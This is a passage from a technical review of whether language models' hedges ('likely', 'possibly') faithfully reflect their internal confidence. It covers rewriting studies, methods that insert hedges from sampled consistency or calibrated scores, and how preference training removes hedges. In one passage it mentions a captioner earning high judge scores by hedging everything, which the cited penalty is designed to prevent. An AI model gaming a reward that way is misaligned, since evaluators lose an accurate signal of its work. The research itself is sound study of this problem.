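The drafting model's distribution is therefore the right standard for faithfulness as long as that model alone chooses the answer. But a developer who mainly wants to warn users about errors has reason to use the editor's confidence too. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, found that probabilities from another, often weaker model predicted GPT-4's errors better than GPT-4's stated confidence on 9 of 12 datasets. Combining the two worked best, with an average score of 84.6%, compared with 80.5% for stated confidence alone and about 73.5% for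 random confidence values. A hedge based on both would be a better warning, but it would not report either model's confidence. The wording could make this clear, for example by attributing the doubt to a second check.

Shi and colleagues draw a related distinction between passing uncertainty on and estimating it again. An editor that judges a finished answer is estimating it again. It may find a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't recover the alternatives the drafting model nearly generated.

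### What rewriting and summarising do to hedges

Most edits that remove hedges are meant to do something else, such as simplify or shorten the text. The best evidence about these edits comes from language models rewriting text written by people. It shows how often the models change hedges, but not how such edits affect the match between a model's own hedges and its internal confidence.

#### Rewriting for style

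Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. A judge model then decided whether each rewrite or its source sounded more certain. Plain paraphrases of scientific findings changed the expressed certainty in 38% to 64% of cases, and rewrites of the findings as newspaper reports changed it in 44% to 75%. The medical rewrites changed it less often, in 13% to 38% of cases.

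Most of the models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they reduced it. In the scientific texts, four of the five models strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences, and the models weakened 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Both changes reduce the contrast between tentative and firm claims. Newspaper conventions explain only part of the effect, since the plain paraphrases showed it too. In a rough comparison, human-written news versions changed certainty in only 24% of cases.

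The human annotators in the study agreed only weakly in their judgements of certainty. The judge model matched their average rating better than a typical annotator did, so the overall direction of the results is more trustworthy than the rating of any one sentence.

Belem and colleagues also measured how strongly each model supported the scientific claims and compared this with how the model had changed their certainty. They found no meaningful relationship, with a rank correlation of about −0.1. When a model chooses hedges for a rewrite, it may therefore make almost no use of its own view of the claim, even if it has relevant knowledge.

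Telling the models to preserve certainty, along with two other instructions, cut the share of news rewrites with changed certainty from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so the average shift nearly disappeared, but many individual sentences still had the wrong level of certainty. A developer who checks only whether a filter makes answers sound surer on average would miss these errors.

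#### Shortening and simplifying

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested summaries and plain-language versions of 1,200 clinical documents. For each of 9,184 findings, they marked the words that showed how certain it was, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia". The table gives the range across three models. The last two columns cover only findings that the new text still mentioned.

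| Task and instruction | Finding still mentioned | Same level of certainty | Now stated as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, basic | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary, told to preserve hedges | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Plain language, basic | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Plain language, told to preserve hedges | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

The models added doubt to only about 2% of the findings they kept, so nearly all the changes were towards certainty. However, about 35% of the marked findings were firm negatives such as "no pneumonia", so the table mixes lost hedges with lost negations. The program that extracted the findings was 82% accurate.

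When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a finding was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. But under the basic instructions, it preserved the level in fewer than half of the findings it kept, so an inability to interpret hedges doesn't fully explain why the models lost them.

Summaries can also make a claim stronger without changing its hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for changes in scope, such as turning a result about one study's participants into a general statement, or a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, while Claude models did so much less often. The odds of a broad conclusion were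 nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts.

Asking for accuracy almost doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut those odds by 76%. In Belem and colleagues' study, however, removing randomness increased the changes in certainty. The two studies measure different things, and a setting that preserves a claim's scope may not preserve its hedges.

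Conversational hedges may be easier to lose than formal ones. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), models summarised transcripts of Japanese medical videos. Conversational hedges decreased, while formal hedges increased by a smaller amount. A chatbot's "I think" may be lost in the same way. The format in which information is stored can also remove doubt before any rewriting takes place. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a system that stored an author's information and answered recipients' questions about it. The storage format didn't adequately separate stated facts from inferences and uncertain claims, so the system presented them all with equal confidence.

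A filter might delete around 40% of a model's hedges if it treated them as these models treated the clinicians'. In the 100-answer example, that would remove about half of the information if the deletions were unrelated to the model's confidence. That condition would have to be measured, because a filter that deleted mostly the unnecessary hedges on confident answers would strengthen the link between stated and internal confidence.

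### Edited hedges in later turns

A chat system usually sends the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message. If the system stores the edited answer, "It is possibly A" becomes part of the input for the next answer and can change the model's internal confidence.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, showed that such wording can affect accuracy. They inserted 50 expressions of certainty or doubt just before a model answered trivia questions. GPT-3 was right 42% of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56% of the time after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Across four datasets, its accuracy averaged 47% after expressions of doubt and 40% after expressions of certainty. The difference was smaller in GPT-4, which on one dataset was right 82% of the time after hedges and 79% of the time after expressions of strong certainty.

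Expressions of doubt also spread GPT-3's probability slightly more evenly over the possible next tokens. On the same trivia set, the entropy was 2.98 after expressions of doubt and 2.92 after expressions of certainty. A hedge added without checking the model's confidence could therefore lower its confidence in the next answer, which would make the hedge a little more accurate after the fact. But the expressions in this experiment came immediately before the answer, and a hedge in a chat history may be hundreds of words away.

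*Not One Belief* tested newer models in conversation and found that the content of a message mattered far more than its stance. Qwen2.5 7B gave 81 wrong answers that it did not correct when asked once to answer again. Repeating the request corrected two of them, while supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%. A bare objection such as "I think that's wrong" could still make the model abandon correct answers. This suggests that a hedge without an alternative answer would rarely correct an error but might lead the model to abandon a correct answer. However, these messages came from the user, and a model may respond differently to doubt expressed in its own earlier answer. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment, models gave the same answer a higher P(True) when it appeared in the assistant's turn, which is a reason to expect such a difference.

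Other researchers have written measured confidence into the conversation history. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, found that this made models' answers more stable when users challenged them, without reducing accuracy. Their score is a length-normalised probability that includes the fixed words "The correct answer:". These words are easy to predict and raise the score, so doubtful answers may appear fairly safe in the history. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) places a calibrated score beside each earlier answer and reports relatively stable accuracy over several turns in two models. Replacing these scores with arbitrary ones would show whether the stability comes from the measurement or just from the presence of a number.

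Repeated editing is a greater concern than models building on their own answers. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase its own paraphrases of radiology sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. A system that rewrites its whole history at every turn could lose hedges in the same way. Building on earlier answers doesn't necessarily make models more confident. In a small test reported in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by about 3 percentage points over five turns, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change.

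A developer can prevent edits from affecting later answers by showing the user the edited text but keeping the original draft in the model's conversation history. But the user and the model then have different records of the conversation. If the user asks why the answer was only "possibly" A, the model's history contains "It is A", and the model has to explain a hedge it never wrote.

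## Adding hedges from a measured confidence signal

In a signal-driven edit, a program estimates how confident the model is in its answer and then chooses a hedge to match. But existing systems measure different things, and some match the hedge to accuracy instead of internal confidence.

### Setting the tone from predicted correctness

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, built an early system of this kind for BlenderBot, a chatbot for casual conversation. BlenderBot answered fewer than 5% of their trivia questions correctly, but human annotators rated 28% of its replies as confident. Only 13.7% of those confident replies were correct.

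Mielke and colleagues added two components to BlenderBot. The first, a small network called the calibrator, uses BlenderBot's activations for the question and the reply to predict the probability that the reply is correct. They trained it on 50,000 replies that a program had marked right or wrong. The second, a fine-tuned copy of BlenderBot, rewrites the reply using a special token that sets how confident the reply should sound. The system selects a confident tone if the predicted probability is above 0.375 and an uncertain one otherwise.

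After the edit, 38.9% of the confident replies were correct, but only 72 of the 3,793 replies were confident, down from 1,062. Based on these figures, about 145 of BlenderBot's roughly 180 correct replies sounded confident before the edit, and only about 28 did afterward. If we treat tone as a score with two values, its AUROC falls from about 0.77 to 0.57. The original tone did well partly because BlenderBot's unsure replies often contained no answer. The edited tone did poorly because the threshold was strict and the system had only two tones. A finer scale of hedges would have kept more of the calibrator's information.

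The calibrator predicts correctness, not internal confidence, and it may not need the model's activations. Mielke and colleagues report that a version given only the question was almost as reliable. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was lower, at 0.006 compared with 0.018 for the full version, but a calibrator that predicted 5% for every reply would also have an ECE near zero. Log loss, which is higher when a prediction gave less probability to the actual outcome, distinguishes the calibrators better. It would be about 0.19 for the constant prediction, and it was 0.180 for the question-only version and 0.165 for the full one. The question alone therefore provided about half of the improvement over the constant prediction. A separate language model given only text reached 0.164, so the activations added little information beyond the text.

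### From repeated samples to a phrase

Eikema and colleagues base the hedge on sample consistency, which does measure internal confidence. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sample a reply from the model.
2. Split the reply into separate claims.
3. Estimate the consistency of each claim, as the share of other replies that don't contradict it.
4. Look up the phrase for that consistency and add it to the claim.
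5. Join the hedged claims into a new reply.

They do this for ten replies to each question and compare each reply with the other nine. A reply always agrees with itself, so counting it would inflate the estimate. The phrases come from this table:

| Consistency | Phrase |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | Impossible |
| Above 0.10, up to 0.20 | Almost impossible |
| Above 0.20, up to 0.30 | Unlikely |
| Above 0.30, up to 0.40 | Somewhat doubtful |
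| Above 0.40, up to 0.55 | Possible |
| Above 0.55, up to 0.70 | Likely |
| Above 0.70, up to 0.80 | Quite likely |
| Above 0.80, up to 0.90 | Very likely |
| Above 0.90 | Certain |

In the ten-sample case, answer A has a consistency of 0.6, so "It is A" becomes "It is likely A". Excluding the reply being hedged from the count lowers the consistency to 5/9, or 0.56, which is still just inside the range for "likely". Answer B has a consistency of 0.3, so it is labeled "unlikely". The single reply that gave C becomes "It is impossible that it is C".

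That last sentence shows a weakness at the bottom of the table. The model gives C about one time in ten, so a reader would expect a phrase such as "my wild guess is C", but "impossible" denies the answer instead of weakening it. If a question has many plausible answers, ten replies might name ten different people, and the procedure would call all ten impossible even if one was right. A model trained on such data later used "impossible" in about a third of its answers on PopQA, so the problem is not rare.

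The phrase also depends on the sampling temperature. Eikema and colleagues sample at the model's own probabilities because other settings would distort the estimate. At temperature 0.5, A has a probability of 0.78 and the phrase becomes "quite likely". Close to zero, it becomes "certain". A service that runs its model at a low temperature therefore has to decide whether its hedges describe the model's own probabilities, which would make A "likely", or the answers a user would get by asking again, which would almost always be A.

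A second language model can rewrite the sentence to include the hedge, or a program can append a fixed sentence such as "It is likely." Appending is clumsier but leaves the original words intact.

### Why hedging leaves the answers' probabilities unchanged

The program measures confidence before the edit, so the hedge is accurate only if the measurement still applies afterwards. Eikema and colleagues show that it does if the edit changes only the hedge.

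Let Y be a reply sampled from the model and f(Y) the same reply after hedging. Let n be a function that ignores hedges and phrasing and returns only the content, so that "It is A" and "It is likely A" both give A. If the edit never changes the content, then n(f(y)) = n(y) for every reply y, and therefore:

P(n(f(Y)) = A) = P(n(Y) = A)

The distribution of f(Y) is the pushforward of the original distribution, meaning that a fixed rule relabels each outcome without changing its probability. In the ten-sample case, A keeps its probability of 0.6, so "likely" still describes it correctly after the edit.

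The argument holds even if the hedges are inaccurate. A filter that adds "possibly" to every reply without measuring confidence also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Measuring confidence makes the added hedge match those probabilities.

The argument holds only if the rewriter never changes an answer, even to correct it, never adds or drops a claim, and never turns the reply into a refusal. Appending a fixed sentence always meets this condition, but a language model used as the rewriter has to be tested. If it replaced 12% of the A answers with something else, the probability of A would fall from 0.6 to 0.53, and the right phrase would be "possible".

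When Mielke and colleagues used BlenderBot's rewriter to make replies sound confident, 88.5% of the replies that had been correct stayed correct. An earlier version, which could set the tone but hadn't learned to preserve the answer, kept only 56.8% correct. In one case, BlenderBot called the frogmouth, which is a bird, a legless reptile, and the rewritten reply suggested with some doubt that it was a freshwater fish. The hedge was appropriate for a wrong answer, but the calibrator had scored the reptile answer, not the fish answer. Current models probably preserve content much better, though a developer can easily check by removing the hedges and comparing the text before and after the edit.

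### Scaling the signal to match accuracy

Yeh and colleagues choose hedges in a similar way but first adjust the confidence to match how often the model is right. They call the method retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration. One version measures confidence by how sure the draft sounds, another uses token probabilities, and a third uses the meanings of 20 sampled replies. The third version works as follows.

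The program groups the replies by meaning and keeps one from the largest group. It represents the confidence in that reply as a beta distribution, where α is the number of replies in the largest group and β is the number of other replies. For the ten samples, α = 6 and β = 4, so the mean is 0.6.

Next comes Platt scaling, which fits a curve to earlier answers that a grader has marked right or wrong:

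new mean = σ(w × logit(old mean) + b)

The logit of m is ln(m / (1 − m)), and σ is the inverse function. The fit determines w and b. The formula is easier to follow in odds, where it becomes:

new odds = eᵇ × (old odds)ʷ

Suppose an overconfident model has w = 0.5 and eᵇ = 0.5. A mean of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5. The square root of 1.5 is 1.22, and half of that gives odds of 0.61, or a probability of 0.38. The program keeps α + β at 10, so the new distribution has α = 3.8 and β = 6.2.

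The program then looks for hedges with a similar distribution. To build the list of hedges, Yeh and colleagues had a language model write 20 sentences with each one, such as a hedged version of "The neighbour is home". Three other models each rated three times how sure every sentence sounded, and Yeh and colleagues summarised the ratings for each hedge with a beta distribution. The program picks the 30 hedges with the closest means, then narrows these to the five whose whole distributions are most similar. A language model receives the five hedges and rewrites the reply.

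Matching whole distributions is harder to justify than matching means. The spread of a hedge's distribution shows how much its ratings vary, but the spread for the sampled replies depends partly on how many are drawn, because α + β always equals that number. Drawing 40 replies instead of 20 would make the target distribution narrower, and could change the hedge, even if the replies were split in the same proportions and readers understood hedges the same way.

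#### Comparison with prompted hedging

Yeh and colleagues tested five open-weight models on three datasets: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a given passage), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They fitted the scaling on 30% of each dataset and tested on the rest. For comparison, they also told the models to hedge when uncertain. The table shows a version of ECE that accepts distributions, averaged over the five models.

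| Dataset and score | Unedited | Told to hedge | Edit based on draft's wording | Edit based on token probability | Edit based on sampled meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ECE | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| SQuAD 2.0, ECE | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| TruthfulQA, ECE | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| MMLU, AUROC | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0, AUROC | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
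| TruthfulQA, AUROC | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

All three kinds of edit improved calibration far more than the instruction to hedge did, but only the edit based on sampled meanings clearly passed the stricter test of discrimination. On SQuAD 2.0, the edit based on the draft's wording nearly halved the ECE, but the AUROC stayed at chance.

The sampled meanings had an AUROC of about 0.65 on each dataset before the program turned them into words, so even this edit relied on only a modest signal. On SQuAD 2.0, the conversion lost some of that signal.

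The results also varied between models. Faithfulness Divergence, which measures how much the truth would surprise readers (lower is better), improved in 42 of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and signal. The three exceptions were all on MMLU, where gpt-oss-20b's score rose from 0.58 to 1.12 when the signal was the draft's wording and to 1.33 when it was token probability. Telling that model to hedge gave 0.53, better than any of the edits.

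A scaling curve fitted on one dataset also helped on the others. With sampled meanings, it cut the ECE by 30% to 62% on average. But the models were overconfident on all three datasets, so any curve that lowered confidence would have helped to some extent. The benefit might not carry over to a task where the model is underconfident.

#### Language models as readers

These results depend on language models at nearly every step. The three models that rated the hedges also rated how sure the edited answers sounded. If all three rate "presumably" as more confident than people do, the program will choose it for answers that call for a more confident hedge, and the final scores won't show the mistake. In addition, gpt-oss-20b rewrote the answers and graded their correctness, and it was also one of the tested models.

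Yeh and colleagues compared the three raters with people on an existing set of hedged sentences and found a rank correlation of 0.85. The raters' prompt included human ratings of common hedges from the research group that produced the test sentences, which may have raised the agreement. No people rated the edited answers.

In one comparison, the rewriting model's wording followed the signal more closely when it was given a list of hedges than when it was given only the values of α and β and chose its own words. With the list, the rank correlation between the scaled signal and the rated wording was above 0.9. The model preserved the content equally well in both cases.

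### Rewriting for a particular reader

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues use hedges that people have rated, and their method doesn't need extra samples each time the model answers. They first use reinforcement learning to train a model to give a confidence score after each sentence, rewarding scores that match how consistent its samples are. A separate model then turns the scores into words.

The hedges come from two combined collections of human ratings and are sorted into bins 0.05 wide. For a sentence with a score of 0.62, for example, the program draws 20 hedges at random from the bin for 0.60 to 0.65. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receives these lists with the full answer and a description of the intended reader. It removes any hedges already in the text and rewrites all the sentences together to avoid repeating a phrase. The prompt forbids changes to factual content.

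Converting the numerical scores to words changed faithfulness very little on average. In four models tested on ten datasets, the average cMFG* was between 0.82 and 0.84 for the numerical scores and between 0.82 and 0.85 after rewriting. Scores on individual datasets changed more. For Qwen3 8B, rewriting lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.80 on SimpleQA and raised it from 0.82 to 0.87 on a set of mathematics problems. Giving the rewriter five hedges per bin instead of 20 reduced the average for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.82 to 0.77. Using other rewriting models made little difference.

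The high cMFG* is unlikely to come from constant hedging, though constant hedging can also produce a high score. On PopQA, faithfulness was similar at every level of internal confidence. A model that always hedged to the same degree would have been less faithful at one or both ends of the confidence scale.

#### What the human evaluation measured

Three graduate students compared the rewritten answers with those of models trained by Eikema and colleagues' method. They judged 120 examples, each with three answers from each method, in random order and without the methods' names. They preferred the rewritten answers in 98% of comparisons for both diversity and naturalness, 95% for helpfulness and 96% for suitability to the context. The students agreed closely with one another.

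The examples help explain this result. Asked who produced the film *Compliance*, a model trained by the older method replied that the producer was "quite likely" unknown to it. A rewritten answer named Sophia Lin and added that the model wasn't very confident. But the students didn't estimate either model's internal confidence and had no information about it. Their preferences are good evidence that the rewritten answers read better, while the evidence that the hedges are faithful still comes from a language model's ratings of the wording.

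Natural phrasing can also add claims that nobody has checked. Another rewritten answer about the film began with "I vaguely recall", which suggests a memory. The rewriter had a score and a list of phrases with similar ratings, but no information about how the model had arrived at the answer. "Possibly" would have expressed similar doubt without suggesting a memory.

### When internal confidence and accuracy disagree

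When a model is more consistent than accurate, no hedge can be both faithful and calibrated. Suppose its consistency on a group of answers is 0.9, but only 60% are correct. Eikema and colleagues' procedure adds "very likely", while Yeh and colleagues' scaling lowers 0.9 to 0.6, which corresponds to "likely" in the same table. If we take each phrase at its numerical value, scaling removes a calibration error of 0.3 but lowers faithfulness from 1.0 to 0.7, a loss that developers will miss if they report only the improvement in calibration.

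Scaling can preserve the link to internal confidence. With a positive w, an answer with higher consistency also gets a higher scaled value, so the answers stay in the same order. But each phrase covers a range of values, and scaling can move different values into the range of the same phrase. The table uses the earlier curve, with w = 0.5 and eᵇ = 0.5.

| Consistency | Phrase without scaling | Scaled value | Phrase after scaling |
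|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Very likely | 0.60 | Likely |
| 0.8 | Quite likely | 0.50 | Possible |
| 0.7 | Likely | 0.43 | Possible |
| 0.6 | Likely | 0.38 | Somewhat doubtful |
| 0.3 | Unlikely | 0.25 | Unlikely |

The link between stated and internal confidence disappears if internal confidence doesn't predict correctness. The fitted w is then close to zero, and every answer gets a value near the model's overall accuracy. If that accuracy is 50%, the editor will write "possible" every time. On questions where the model is most confident in its misconceptions, w could be negative, and the editor would add the strongest hedges to the model's most confident answers.

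Liu, Caciularu and colleagues consider the trade-off inherent and say the choice depends on the application. A researcher studying the model, or a user who wants to know whether it would give the same answer again, needs the unscaled hedge. A service meant to warn people about errors should scale its hedges and describe them as estimates of accuracy. An answer could also give both: "The model answers A nine times in ten, but it is right on only about 60% of such questions."

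### Where signal-driven edits can go wrong

#### Noise in the signal

Small samples often lead to the wrong phrase. If the true consistency of an answer is 0.6, ten fresh samples give the right phrase, "likely", only if six or seven agree, which happens 47% of the time. Twenty samples do no better, because 0.6 is close to the edge of the range, and even 100 samples give the right phrase only about 80% of the time. A shorter table with wider ranges would be more reliable, though less precise.

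The judge that looks for contradictions adds its own errors. In a check by Eikema and colleagues, GPT-5 judged 92% of pairs correctly. If it mistook 8% of agreeing pairs for contradictions, an answer the model gave every time would have an average consistency of 0.92, barely enough for "certain". Some judges also misread hedges, treating "It is almost impossible that it is A" as contradicting "It is A", so the researchers told theirs to ignore hedges when comparing answers.

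#### Wrongly split claims

Suppose a model replies, "It is A, which opened in 1998." All its samples name A, but only half give that year. If the program splits the reply into two claims, it can state A firmly and add "possibly" to the year. If it treats the reply as one claim, half the samples contradict it, and "possibly" applies to both parts. The average faithfulness then falls from 1.0 to 0.75, and the reader gets an unnecessary warning about A.

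Eikema and colleagues did not split answers into separate claims when preparing their training data, because at least 98% of the short answers contained a single claim. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues assign one score per sentence, which saves work but gives a well-known fact and a doubtful one the same score when they appear in the same sentence.

#### The cost of sampling

The version based on sampled meanings generates 20 replies, groups them and rewrites the chosen one, whereas an ordinary chatbot generates a single reply. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their best signal takes a lot of computation. Eikema and colleagues consider their procedure too slow for interactive use and run it in advance to produce training data. Preparing hedged versions of about 56,500 answers, using both methods of adding the phrase, took 15 hours.

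Predicting the consistency without sampling takes less computation. Eikema and colleagues trained a version of OLMo2 13B to estimate an answer's consistency from the question and answer alone. Its estimates had a good average score, with a cMFG of 0.81 on PopQA. But none of its 932 estimates was above 0.80, so an editor that relied on it would never write "very likely" or "certain", even for the most consistent answers, which need the least hedging.

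#### Long answers

Checking a long answer takes many comparisons (300 for 15 claims and 20 samples), and the samples may not cover the same points. Suppose one reply says that a building's architect studied in Vienna, and no other reply mentions the architect's education. Nothing contradicts the claim, so its consistency under Eikema and colleagues' definition is 1.0, and the editor writes "certain". Liu, Caciularu and colleagues count such a case as half a contradiction, which gives 0.5 and "possible". The lower value seems safer because a detail that appears in only one reply may well be invented, but it also adds doubt to true details that the other replies left out.

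Neither rule has been tested much on long texts. Eikema and colleagues tested only short factual answers. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues included mathematics problems with several sentences of working, but they generally limited answers to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words.

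## Training that changes how much a model hedges

Developers rarely set out to train hedges away, but a model can lose them while it learns to write answers that people like.

### How preference training removes hedges

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If hedged answers score low, the chat model learns to leave hedges out, even when its sampled answers to the same question disagree with each other.

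*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found signs of a bias against hedging in both preference datasets and direct comparisons. Across four datasets, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The bias was specifically against doubt, since people didn't favour emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" over plain statements.

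A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. On questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic statements and −1.86 for hedged statements. In most reward models, the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that people will prefer one answer to the other, so a gap of 5.89 would mean that people prefer the plain answer to the hedged one more than 99% of the time. The comparison with the human choices is rough, because the capital-city answers differed in little except their wording, while the texts that people compared differed in many ways.

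Results from the chat models fit the same explanation. In the GPT-3 family, the version trained on human feedback wrote more emphatic phrases than hedges, whereas the base model and a version fine-tuned on instructions wrote more hedges.

*Relying on the Unreliable* used models from 2023, but the bias against hedges has lasted. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions, measuring how often each model scored a hedged correct answer above a flatly stated wrong one, as a good reward model should. The rate was below half in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and only 26.5% for one Llama-based model on mathematics problems. A correction designed to cancel the bias raised the rate in all 20 combinations and left only three below half. But a reward model that no longer penalises hedges doesn't necessarily reward them where they are warranted.

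Other training pressures may have similar effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues, without testing it directly, that penalising long answers also removes hedges.

Preference training can also add hedges, if the judge rates hedged answers higher. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model rated the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. LLaVA was then trained on these ratings with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Across three tests, the number of times it used "appears to" and close variants rose from 798 to 1,681, and "seems to" rose from 100 to 407.

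Some developers penalise hedges to prevent this. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training image captioners that sets a hedge allowance based on the caption's length and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge beyond it, so five excess hedges reduce the reward by 39%. This stops a captioner from getting a high score from the judge by hedging everything. But like a blind edit, the penalty doesn't depend on whether the captioner is unsure. A captioner that hedges ten details because it is unsure of them loses as much as one that hedges ten at random.

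### New wording or new answers?

Training can change a model's answers as well as how much it hedges. Suppose a model gives A in six of ten samples and writes "It is likely A", which has a decisiveness of 0.6. Suppose also that 60% of such answers are correct before and after training.

| What training changes | Typical answer | Samples that give A | Faithfulness (F) | Gap between wording and accuracy |
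|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "It is likely A" | 6 of 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The wording | "It is A" | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The answers | "It is likely A" | 10 of 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both | "It is A" | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the model always gives the same answer and states it with certainty, so faithfulness is perfect. But the model is wrong as often as before, and readers no longer get any warning from its wording. A faithfulness score taken after training can't reveal this loss, so we also have to compare the model's samples from before and after training.

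Two papers offer evidence that training makes models surer of their answers. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B with reinforcement learning and found that the entropy of its output fell steadily, meaning that probability became concentrated on fewer options. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Llama 3.1 8B through the stages of the Tülu 3 training recipe and counted errors made with high internal confidence. Their share was about 0.3% in the base model, 1.16% after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.79% after DPO and 3.83% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The paper acknowledges that chat models write longer answers than base models, which can distort confidence scores based on token probabilities. This would explain the first increase more easily than the later ones, because the last three models are all chat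 models.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that fine-tuning tended to make probability-based scores too high for the quality of the answers, and consistency-based scores too low. In many cases the score changed but the quality of the answer didn't. Training could therefore appear to make a model more confident by one measure and less confident by another.

If training distorts internal confidence, it is less obvious what a hedge should report. Yona, Geva and Matias argue that the base model is often the best guide to what a model knows, and call for training methods that preserve this information. But they also want a faithful hedge to show users whether the deployed model would give the same answer again, and a hedge based on the base model's distribution can do that only if later training leaves the distribution largely intact.

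### Training towards correctness

The first attempts to train models to express uncertainty were meant to match stated confidence to accuracy. According to Eikema and colleagues, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to add statements such as "high confidence" that reflected how likely its answers were to be correct. Band and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to long texts with many claims, combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning so that the hedges in a text would match how often its claims were right.

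Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the aim directly into the reward. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtract a penalty for poor calibration:

R = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence q equal to p. That reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². For p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 0.6, but only 0.20 if it states 1. Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

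A logarithmic penalty lacks this second property. An answer with a 10% chance of being correct, stated with 10% confidence, would earn about −0.23 on average. A nonsense answer that is sure to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0, so training would favor it over the answer that might be correct.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to create uncertainty. The table also gives averages for six other datasets.

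| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration term barely reduced accuracy, and it improved both calibration and discrimination. In the model trained only for correctness, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, but the token probabilities of the same answers had an AUROC of 0.72. The output distribution therefore still contained information about correctness that the stated confidence did not reflect. The token probabilities were far too high overall, with an ECE of 0.36, because the model usually settled on an answer while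 reasoning and then only had to write it out.

A simpler method matched this reward in one comparison. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) scored several methods on HotpotQA by how many errors remain as a user rejects the least confident answers, where lower is better. Damani and colleagues' method scored 0.51, the same as a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, with confidence measured by agreement among eight samples. A newer reinforcement learning method scored 0.44. Training can thus replace repeated sampling with a single reply, but this comparison provides no evidence that the calibration reward taught the model more about its errors than sampling would reveal.

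Reinforcement learning has an advantage over fine-tuning on examples. If the right confidence score is 9, ordinary fine-tuning treats 8 and 1 as equally wrong, while a reward can give 8 partial credit. As expected, *LoVeC* (2025) found that after reinforcement learning, models gave higher probabilities to scores near the one they chose than to distant scores. After fine-tuning, the probabilities showed little or no such pattern.

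#### A mixed target

In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues tried to include some internal confidence in the target. They sample ten answers to a question and start from the share that are correct. If some are correct, they add a little when the wrong answers are scattered, because no single wrong answer then competes strongly with the right one. If none are correct, the target ranges from 0, when all ten answers differ, to 0.25, when all ten are the same.

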